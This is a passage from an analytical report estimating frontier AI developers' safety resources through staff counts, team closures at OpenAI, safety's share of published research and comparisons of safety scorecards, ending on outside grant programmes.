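The two OpenAI figures, 10 percent of staff and less than 2 percent, count different groups. The 30 people in the 2022 count included those who were aligning the models OpenAI already had in use. Aschenbrenner counted only the team working on scalable alignment, which means aligning systems too capable for people to supervise reliably. Alignment's share of staff therefore almost certainly didn't fall as much within a year as the two figures suggest.

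Aschenbrenner didn't blame OpenAI for having so few people. He thought it would have loved to hire more, but that few great researchers were working on the problem. A low safety share in 2023 could therefore reflect a shortage of candidates as well as a company's priorities.

### Growth at Google DeepMind and losses at OpenAI

Google DeepMind's main team for technical work on extreme risks grew by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent in the first part of 2024. In August 2024 the team said it had 30 to 50 people, depending on where one drew the boundary. That range excluded staff who worked on present-day safety.

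At these two growth rates, the team grew by a factor of 1.9 (1.39 × 1.37), so it must have had 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023. Aschenbrenner's figure of 10 to 20 overlaps with that range, which makes both more believable. The team evolved from DeepMind's earlier alignment teams, so the counts probably cover much the same group.

It is unclear whether the team's share of the company also rose. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, which, according to Aschenbrenner, had almost no alignment researchers, so the merger increased total staff but added hardly anyone to the safety team. If total staff grew by more than 90 percent between the start of 2023 and August 2024, the safety team's share fell even though the team nearly doubled.

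Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman that the number of people there working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products.

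Kokotajlo gave round numbers from memory, and he was a critic of the company. But besides Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the article names eight people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. That is most of the 14 departures his numbers imply. In its statement for the article, OpenAI defended its safety record but didn't give a different count.

The article doesn't give OpenAI's total staff, but the group's share clearly fell, because the group lost almost half of its staff while OpenAI was growing. If OpenAI had at least the 400 people it had in March 2023, the remaining 16 were at most 4 percent of its staff.

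### Safety teams that OpenAI closed

OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, the first of several safety teams to close. The next was AGI Readiness, led by Miles Brundage. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) describes the team's job as thinking about policies to help both the company and society. Brundage resigned in October 2024, and the team closed. NBC DFW reported that he wrote that its members would move to other teams. There seems to be no public count of those members.

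OpenAI had created another team, Mission Alignment, a month earlier. By February 2026 it had disbanded that team too and reassigned its seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the other members' new roles.

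Mission Alignment had a different job from Superalignment, though Gizmodo suggests it was that team's successor. Platformer reports that OpenAI set up Mission Alignment to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Closing it may have reduced OpenAI's technical research only slightly or not at all.

A larger reorganisation followed in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that the safety teams now answer to Mia Glaese, who holds the new post of vice president of research and safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) adds that Achiam, the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had earlier led safety teams, also left that summer. The chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer left in the same weeks, and OpenAI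 was filling some of the vacancies, so these departures don't show that safety's share fell.

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that both accounts describe the same arrangement, with different senior people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Someone counting safety staff by team could record the loss of a team or no change, depending on which account they believed.

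In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment employees. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their work had included research on monitoring models' written reasoning, alignment tests, and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). Three people would be a fifth of the 15 technical safety researchers McAleese guessed OpenAI had in 2025, but 1.5 percent of the roughly 200 safety staff in Mentat's looser figure.

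### Telling dispersal from reduction

OpenAI usually explains these closures by saying that safety work continues inside other teams. In July 2026 its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that safety should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. OpenAI had already announced organisational changes to integrate research, product and safety when Amodei left in 2020, before any of the closures.

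A reasonable argument for having safety specialists sit with the engineers is that they can find problems while a model is still in training, whereas a separate team may write warnings that nobody acts on. The argument against is that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a launch. Both arguments are about the influence of safety staff, which a company could change without changing their number.

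A company that closes a safety team can truthfully say the work has moved into other teams whether its safety staffing stayed the same or fell. Suppose the team had ten people, of whom two leave the company and eight move to other teams. If the eight keep doing safety work full-time and the company replaces the two who left, it still has ten full-time equivalents working on safety. If the eight now spend a quarter of their time on safety and the company doesn't replace the other two, it has two.

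The best evidence would be the company's count of full-time equivalents working on safety just before a safety team closed, and six and twelve months later, using the same definition each time. The count should include new hires, because otherwise an ordinary resignation would look like a cut even if the person was replaced. Records of which projects continued, and how much compute they received, would show whether people who kept their safety titles could still do the work.

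Outsiders can look for weaker signs, such as whether former members still publish on the same subjects, whether the company advertises the empty posts, and whether it still runs the old team's tests on each new model. There is some evidence that OpenAI's safety staff both dispersed to other teams and shrank in number in 2024. Kokotajlo said that some Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could do similar work, but his figures imply that about 14 of the 30 AGI safety staff had left the company.

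Safety work can also spread to more teams because there is more of it. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google DeepMind's safety team did much of the company's work on severe risks in 2024, and that this work has since expanded to "a huge number of teams across Google". They give no headcount. Counting only the original team would miss most of that growth, but counting every team involved would include many people who spend only a little time on safety.

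### Where the share rose or fell

The table pairs counts that cover roughly the same kind of work. The later figures for Anthropic and for OpenAI's alignment research are McAleese's guesses, and Mentat gave OpenAI's figure of 200 without a source.

| Developer and work counted | Earlier count | Later count | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment and interpretability | 20–30 of just over 100 (at most 20–30%), March 2023 | 40 of at least 1,000 (at most 4%), September 2025 | Fell |
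| OpenAI, AGI safety | About 30, total unknown, early 2024 | About 16, total unknown, August 2024 | Fell |
| OpenAI, alignment research | 30 of about 290 (10%), 2022 | 15, total unknown, September 2025 | Probably fell |
| OpenAI, safety of current models, then all safety | Over 100 of 400 or more (roughly 25%), mid-2023 | About 200, total unknown, 2026 | Probably fell |
| Google DeepMind, technical work on extreme risks | 10–20 of over 1,000 (at most 1–2%), March 2023 | 30–50, total unknown, August 2024 | Unknown |

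Anthropic is the only developer here with a total at both dates. Its safety staff grew, but the company grew about tenfold. To keep even a 20 percent share, it would have needed 200 safety researchers in 2025. McAleese may well have undercounted, but he probably didn't miss four out of every five, as that figure would imply.

If 200 people did OpenAI's broader safety work, they would make up 25 percent of a company with 800 staff. OpenAI was surely much larger, since it had about 700 job openings in March 2026. Mentat also mentions a report that the company planned to nearly double its staff during 2026, in which case its safety staff would have to nearly double too to keep their share.

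Combined figures for several developers can hide the fall in safety's share. Aschenbrenner's figures for three developers add up to 37 to 57 people out of about 1,500, or 2.5 to 3.8 percent. Olson's figure for four developers in March 2026, three years later, is similar at 3.4 percent, but she probably counted a much wider range of jobs. McAleese's count of 85 technical researchers at the same three developers is closer to what Aschenbrenner counted. Those 85 would have been at least 2.5 percent of staff in September 2025 only if the three developers together had no more than 3,400 employees, which is less than a third of Olson's total six months later.

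Part of the fall in safety's share comes from hiring in other departments, especially sales. In the year to March 2026, the share of job openings in sales and related work nearly doubled at Anthropic and rose by more than half at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI.

Hiring sales staff would not change the share of researchers who work on safety, but the only figure for that share is OpenAI's 21 percent in 2022. If only a third of Anthropic's 1,000 staff in 2025 were researchers, its 40 safety researchers would have been 12 percent of them. That is still well below Anthropic's 2023 share, even assuming that all its staff that year were researchers.

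## Safety's share of published research

Papers are public and dated, so outsiders can count them by year far more easily than they can count staff. A publication share is the number of safety papers in a collection, or corpus, divided by the number of all AI papers in it. Calculating it requires choosing a corpus and deciding which of its papers are about safety.

A corpus can range from one company's website to most of the world's academic literature. People can sort a few dozen papers by hand, but for thousands they search for keywords, train a classifier on hand-labelled examples, or ask a language model to judge each title and abstract.

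### How a wider definition changes the share

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) matched papers against its own lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to check every paper with at least one match. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both.

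Suppose these papers came from a corpus of 100,000 AI papers (an invented total).

| What counts as safety | Papers | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that match only safety keywords | 2,874 | 2.9% |
| The same, plus papers that match both kinds | 3,483 | 3.5% |
| The same, plus papers that match only ethics keywords | 6,442 | 6.4% |

Safety's share of published research is more than twice as large under the widest definition as under the narrowest. Some people would defend the last row. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) argues that the field treats racism as a matter of ethics or bias, and so doesn't count its effects on Black people among catastrophic harms.

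### The 2 percent estimate

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University has tried to measure safety's share of research across the whole AI field. In 2024, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2 percent of AI research. A 2025 update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, again about 2 percent of the total.

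Safety research grew by 312 percent between 2018 and 2023, roughly quadrupling. The 2 percent figure covers all six years together, so safety's share could have risen during that period. If AI research as a whole only doubled, safety's share roughly doubled too.

ETO defines safety research broadly, as research on making AI systems do their job with few harmful side effects once people are using them. The definition includes explainability, unwanted bias and robustness (how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs), but leaves out most work on public policy and privacy. Research on making a medical image classifier more robust could therefore count as safety.

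ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each article as safety research or not. When other researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, their labels matched the first ones only 75 percent of the time. ETO used the labelled articles to develop a classifier and ran it on the AI articles in its corpus. According to ETO's *Documentation*, 73 percent of the articles that the classifier marked as safety in tests were about safety (its precision), and it found 80 percent of the safety articles in those tests (its recall).

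False positives raise the measured share, while missed articles lower it. If both rates held for the whole corpus, the errors would nearly cancel, and a measured 2 percent would mean a true share of about 1.8 percent (2 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798). But ETO took some of the labelled articles from safety-related conferences and workshops, so safety was probably much more common among them than in AI research generally. Other articles outnumber safety articles by about fifty to one in the full corpus, so if the classifier wrongly marked 1 percent of them as safety, about half of the measured 2 percent would be false positives.

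ETO also leaves out articles published only in Chinese. This probably raises safety's share a little, because safety seems to make up a smaller share of AI research at Chinese organisations than of AI research overall. The share is higher for American authors. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that safety made up 5 percent of the 172,621 AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021.

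The latest data, for 2019 to 2024, suggest a somewhat higher worldwide share, about 2.8 percent. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21 percent of the world total, so the total is about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, or roughly 10 percent of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles in all. If medicine's true share is between 9 and 11 percent, safety's is between 2.5 and 3.1 percent.

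Part of this rise may come from changes in ETO's data. The previous version implied about 13,500 safety articles with American authors (30 percent of 45,000). The new version has fewer, even though it replaces 2018 with 2024, when researchers published far more.

The safety share in ETO's data is poor evidence of what frontier developers do. In the 2018–2023 data, Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford published the most safety articles. In the newer data, Carnegie Mellon leads with 646, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. The top ten companies include the car-parts maker Robert Bosch, with 93 articles, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

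### Papers at the leading conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* provides more recent data. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the leading machine-learning conferences. Its definition of safety is narrower than ETO's, covering misalignment and the risks of frontier AI but putting explainability, reliability and fairness in other classes.

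| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Silva used a similar definition for 69,290 papers at ten conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. The two counts share many papers because Silva's ten conferences include these three. But their definitions and classifiers differ, so their agreement makes both more credible.

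A narrow definition now gives a larger share than ETO's broad one mainly because the two figures cover different years. From 2019 to 2023, safety made up only 0.9 percent of the papers at the three conferences, about half of ETO's figure for nearly the same period. Most of the growth came after 2023.

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) counted 1,278 papers on "responsible AI", a broader category than safety, at leading conferences in 2024. That is more than three times the 370 safety papers in the table, though the two counts may not cover the same conferences.

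Conference counts leave out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. Much safety research appears only in those forms, so the counts probably understate safety's share.

Counts of each company's conference papers also depend on how joint work is credited. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 of the safety papers but led only 42 of them. Most of the recent growth in safety papers has come from elsewhere. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text was available, only 150 had a link to any of the safety organisations, companies or funders on the project's list.

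### Papers from frontier developers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the generative AI papers of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with those of six American universities. It counted 383 company papers on safety and reliability between January 2020 and March 2025, and 2,157 under all generative AI. The paper's overall total only adds up if the 2,157 excludes the safety papers, which would make safety's share 15 percent (383 of 2,540). If the 2,157 includes them, the share was 18 percent. The universities' share was 12 or 13 percent.

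These figures count a whole paper for a company even if only one of its ten authors worked there. For much of their analysis, Strauss and colleagues divided each paper in proportion to its authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper. This reduced the number of papers by about two-fifths.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers looked through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They kept 80 papers on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and put each in the category that fitted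 best.

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that are safer from the start) | 2 |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 |
| Model organisms (models deliberately given a dangerous trait for study) | 1 |
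| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 |
| Control (preventing harm from a model even if it is misaligned) | 0 |

The 80 safety papers can't be converted into a share of published research, because the companies' other papers weren't counted. Any share would also depend on whether work on RLHF counts as safety research. The largest category, with 31 papers, covers RLHF and methods that build on it or might replace it. Classing all of these as capabilities work would leave 49 safety papers.

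Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, because companies have little commercial reason to work on them. Research on model organisms, for example, does little to improve a product. It could also encourage regulation, and a company that has shown how its models might go wrong may find it harder to defend itself in court when one does.

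*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* missed a lot of research. In the paper's forum discussion, a commenter who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability work estimated that about half of it was absent. The team replied that the missing papers had no search term in their titles and no link on the company's website. The team had also used each company's own definition of a paper, so it included Anthropic's "Circuit Updates" but not Google DeepMind's blog posts of a similar standard. The search method and the definition both made Google DeepMind's output look smaller than it was, particularly next to Anthropic's.

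Another commenter took the small number of papers as strong evidence that most safety research happens outside the leading companies. That is surely right by number of papers, but Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each had far more citations for their safety and reliability work than any of the six universities.

### Finke's count of research posts

In January 2026, Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tried to measure safety's share of each company's research directly. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025), and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. He gave only the titles to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He counted an item as safety if its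 safety probability rounded up to 1. He then fitted a curve for each company, assuming that its safety share changed gradually.

Safety's share of Anthropic's published research fell steadily, though Finke had expected it to be well above the other developers' shares. OpenAI's share rose, and Google DeepMind's, which was lower than the other two, seemed to rise slightly. He concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging by recent output alone might rank it level with OpenAI.

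These trends rest on few posts. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years come to about six a year, so reclassifying one post would change that year's share by about 17 percentage points. Finke noted that the 90 percent confidence intervals for the companies overlapped or nearly did.

He thought the biggest flaw in his analysis was that it counted every item equally, whether it was a paper in Google DeepMind's index or a post on the front page of a company's website. OpenAI also seemed more selective than Anthropic about what it published as a blog post. He suggested that safety's share of Anthropic's output might have fallen because its product teams, such as the one behind its coding tool, were publishing more, while the company did as much safety research as before.

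A commenter then pointed out that Anthropic puts many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke hadn't searched. The commenter had Claude list examples, and its answer gave 15 and mentioned that there were many others. If 34 of Anthropic's 86 posts were about safety (the 34 is made up for illustration), adding the 15 would raise its share from 40 to 49 percent. Judging by their titles, most of the missing posts are recent. If so, the omission lowered Anthropic's share most in the last years and could also explain much of the fall. Finke said he would probably have to make a second version that included them.

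### What companies don't publish

Another objection in the comments, which is harder to fix, is that companies often publish safety research but rarely publish research that makes their frontier models more capable. Finke answered that he would have expected at least the successful results to appear after about six months. The commenter replied that even those seldom do. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) supports the commenter, reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size or training data of several of their largest models.

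A company that publishes safety work more readily than other work will appear to do more of it than it does. If safety is a fraction s of all its research projects, and a safety project is r times as likely to be published as any other, then

safety's share of publications = rs ÷ (rs + 1 − s)

The next table applies this to a company where safety is 10 percent of research projects.

| How likely a safety project is to be published, compared with others | Safety's share of publications |
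|---|---|
| Half as likely | 5% |
| Equally likely | 10% |
| Twice as likely | 18% |
| Five times as likely | 36% |
| Ten times as likely | 53% |

Nobody outside the companies knows the real ratio. If it was five to one at the companies that Strauss and colleagues studied, a 15 percent safety share of publications would mean that safety made up only about 3 percent of those companies' research.

The ratio can also change over time. If a company kept safety at 10 percent of its projects but published less of its other work, so that the ratio rose from two to five, safety's share of its publications would double from 18 to 36 percent. This could explain part of OpenAI's rise in Finke's data.

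Companies also keep some safety research secret, which lowers its share of published research. Delaney and colleagues think this is especially likely for robustness research, because a paper on how a company blocks attacks could help attackers get around the defences. Strauss and colleagues suspect that companies avoid publishing findings that might hurt sales or attract regulators. Safety researchers at Google DeepMind told Finke that getting permission to publish was becoming harder.

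Google DeepMind's share is also low because it does much more scientific research than the other two companies and can publish that work without helping its rivals build better chatbots. Those papers increase the total and so reduce safety's share. A fair comparison of the three companies would exclude the scientific papers and include an estimate of the unpublished work on frontier models.

Even a complete list of projects would probably overstate safety's share of resources, because safety experiments tend to be small. A training run that takes 40 percent of a company's research compute for months may produce one technical report, while a small team of safety researchers with a few chips can write several papers in the same time. Finke suggested giving more weight to papers with more authors. The result would be closer to safety's share of staff time, but it wouldn't measure compute.

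## Scorecards that compare developers

Several outside groups publish scorecards that grade developers on safety. They use public documents, such as research papers, test reports and the companies' safety frameworks, and some also send the companies a questionnaire. The graders score this evidence against set criteria or ask experts to judge it. Resources are a small part of what they grade, but the graders look for the same information about every company, including several companies that are missing from most headcounts.

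The most detailed scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Institute has published four editions since November 2024. The latest, Summer 2026, covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Europe's Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

### From evidence to grades

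The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, read the evidence and gave every company a letter grade in the domains they knew best.

Each letter grade has a value, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. A company's score in a domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

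| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
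| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| SpaceXAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Small differences in the overall score mean little. If all seven experts grade a domain and one of them lowers a company's grade by a full letter, its overall score falls by 1/42, or about 0.024. Z.ai is 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, so one such change would reverse their order. Closing the 0.38 gap between Anthropic and OpenAI would take 16. In practice each grade counts for more, because not every expert graded every domain. The Institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed.

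The grades also cover more than a company's safety practices. One indicator records whether the company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe.

### How much resources count

Only two of the 37 indicators are directly about resources, and both belong to the existential safety domain, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. One counts a company's technical safety research papers, and the other covers its support for outside safety researchers through mentoring, funding and access to models. The experts also saw some information about safety teams in the evidence on safety frameworks.

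A few other indicators reflect spending without measuring it. For example, the experts considered whether companies pay outsiders who find flaws in their systems, and whether they run "human uplift trials", which are controlled experiments on how much a model increases people's ability to do harm. A company would have counted as running trials whether it ran one small trial or ten large ones, though none of the nine had run any on the flagship model that the Institute assessed.

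The Institute doesn't fix the weight of any indicator within a domain. If the experts gave the four existential safety indicators equal weight, the two on resources would make up half of that domain and a twelfth of the overall grade. A company that went from an F to an A on both would then gain 0.33 points, which is less than the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. An expert could also ignore the resource indicators. The grading scale for the domain describes the quality of a company's strategy and safeguards, and doesn't mention staff, compute or money.

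The two indicators still affected the results. The Future of Life Institute reports that the experts found no explicit safety strategy at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and graded them above the others only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. Since a D+ is worth 1.3 points and an F is worth 0, this evidence added roughly 0.2 to the overall scores of Anthropic and OpenAI. In the safety frameworks domain, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got slightly higher grades for having dedicated safety teams.

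### The survey question about staff

Answers to one survey question could have settled much of the disagreement between outside headcounts. The question asked companies to name each team that works mainly on technical safety research, describe its purpose, and give its approximate number of full-time equivalent technical staff. Companies were to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research and count each person once, under their main team.

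Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the survey. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a Safety Center that works on product safety, such as classifiers and protection against jailbreaks. OpenAI listed eight groups and projects, including interpretability and dangerous-capability evaluations. Anthropic named four teams "and more", and Meta also gave names without numbers. Google DeepMind seems to have left the question blank. The survey therefore provides no count of safety researchers at any of the nine companies, and it had no questions about compute or budgets.

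### The developers compared on resources alone

The next table puts together what the Institute found on papers, outside support and staff.

| Developer | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Papers in 2025 alone | Support for outside researchers | Answer about safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 20 | Mentoring, funding, free model use | Teams but no number |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | 9 | Mentoring, a research fund | Apparently blank |
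| OpenAI | 28 | 9 | Mentoring, funding, free model use | Teams but no number |
| Meta | 9 | 1 | Early model access for evaluators | Teams but no number |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4 | 2 | Downloadable models | No survey returned |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | Downloadable models | "10+", for product safety |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | Downloadable models | No survey returned |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | Downloadable models | No survey returned |
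| SpaceXAI | 0 | 0 | None found | No survey returned |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 114 of the 127 papers. Google DeepMind is well ahead of OpenAI on this measure, although its overall grade is lower. Google DeepMind also ranks second in McAleese's guesses at the number of safety researchers, with OpenAI third and Meta fourth.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a scorecard called AI Lab Watch, compiled the list of papers up to July 2025. The Institute's staff then extended it and added the Chinese companies, SpaceXAI and Mistral. The list includes only work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment, so it leaves out papers on chatbots' factual errors, for example.

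The change of compilers makes the trends less reliable. Anthropic's total rose from 11 papers in 2024 to 20 in 2025, which may be partly because the new compiler used a looser standard. But Google DeepMind's total fell from 11 to 9 and OpenAI's from 12 to 9, so a looser standard probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Finke found that safety's share of Anthropic's published research had fallen, which could happen even as the number of safety papers rose if the company's other output grew faster.

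None of these figures is a share of a company's resources, which favours big companies. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reports that Max Tegmark, the Institute's chair, declined to speculate on whether the top three lead because they are American or because they are the richest and have worked on this the longest, though he called it "a very interesting question".

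Dividing each developer's 2025 safety papers by Epoch AI's estimate of its compute at the end of that year gives a rough correction for size. Anthropic published about 17 papers per million H100s, compared with 6 at Google DeepMind, 5 at OpenAI, 1 at Meta and none at SpaceXAI. Papers per chip is a crude measure, but Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so its lead in papers doesn't come from having more chips.

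The evidence on outside support is uneven. Google DeepMind gets credit in the grading sheet for a fund of $5 million to $15 million a year, but the source is a third-party directory of grants. The Institute also treats downloadable models as giving outsiders deep access. These models do help safety researchers, and DeepSeek goes further by releasing versions from partway through training. But a company can publish its models without a safety budget, so publishing them is little evidence of the resources it devotes to safety.

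### Why no answer doesn't mean no spending

A developer that leaves a survey answer blank can still do safety work. Google DeepMind is the clearest example, with at least 30 safety staff in 2024 and 40 papers on the Institute's list. Z.ai has no papers on the list but reports at least ten technical staff working on safety. Alibaba Cloud didn't return the survey, but the Institute describes safety work by both its model team and its security team.

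DeepSeek has no papers on the list and didn't return the survey. But Chinese rules require companies that offer generative AI to carry out security assessments before deployment, label generated content and file details of their algorithms with the government, so DeepSeek must spend something on compliance. Much of that spending would count as content moderation or safeguards, and none of it would show up as research on extreme risks.

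The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at SpaceXAI, which is consistent with Mentat's unsourced figure of two or three people. The company had answered the survey for every earlier edition but didn't answer this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The missing survey may have contributed to the fall, but the experts also criticised the company over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors. It's reasonable to conclude that SpaceXAI does little safety research, but readers can't tell from the Index how much it does.

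The Institute deliberately gives companies lower grades for not disclosing information. Returning its survey is one of the ten indicators of information sharing, and when its staff scored whistleblowing policies, they gave 0 points wherever they had no information. This rule makes sense for grading openness, but if it were applied to resources, a company that didn't disclose what it devotes to safety would be treated as devoting nothing. The Institute acknowledges that its reliance on public information makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

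Companies dispute some of the evidence that the experts saw. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud deny American allegations that they have ties to China's military. Google rejects an engineer's claim that it fired him for protesting against its military work for Israel. Both disputes concern conduct rather than the resources these companies devote to safety.

### AI Lab Watch and SaferAI

Two other ratings show how much the companies' ranking depends on what the graders look at. On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman (2025) scored seven companies on actions they could take to make AI safer, with a percentage for each category. He wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When someone asked why the site had so many numbers, he answered that they were much better than nothing and better than any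 existing substitute. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only the companies' published safety frameworks. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), SaferAI scored them on 65 criteria, from 0 percent if a framework didn't mention a principle to 100 percent if the company had implemented it in an exemplary way. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

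| Developer | AI Safety Index, overall score, July 2026 | SaferAI, July 2025 | AI Lab Watch, sharing information on risks, July 2025 | AI Lab Watch, planning, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 35% | 35% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 32% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 13% | 26% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.65 | 18% | 28% | 0% |

Anthropic comes first in three columns and second in the other. The graders disagree most about Google DeepMind, which is first for planning, third in the Index, and fourth in the other two. Some of the disagreement could reflect real change, since the Index is a year newer than the other scores and Google DeepMind revised its safety framework in April 2026.

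SaferAI's scores are the least useful of these for judging resources. In July 2025 it scored Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind, although the Institute's list of safety papers from 2023 to 2025 includes 33 from Google DeepMind and 6 from Meta. A developer's framework can be thorough or vague whatever the size of its safety team, because a few people can write one.

The three ratings' agreement about Anthropic is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because they share material. The Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain, and started its list of papers from Stein-Perlman's. The Institute's experts did their own grading, but they could easily have missed anything that SaferAI or Stein-Perlman overlooked.

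## Money developers give to outside safety research

Frontier developers also support outside AI safety research through grants, fellowships and free use of their models. The AI Safety Index gives them credit for this but doesn't total the amounts. These sums are easier to find than internal budgets because companies announce them. But the announced figure is usually the most a programme might spend, and only some funders later publish what they awarded.

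### The main programmes

In December 2023, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million in partnership with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. The announcement doesn't separate OpenAI's money from Schmidt's. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team five months later. There seems to be no public total of what the programme paid out.

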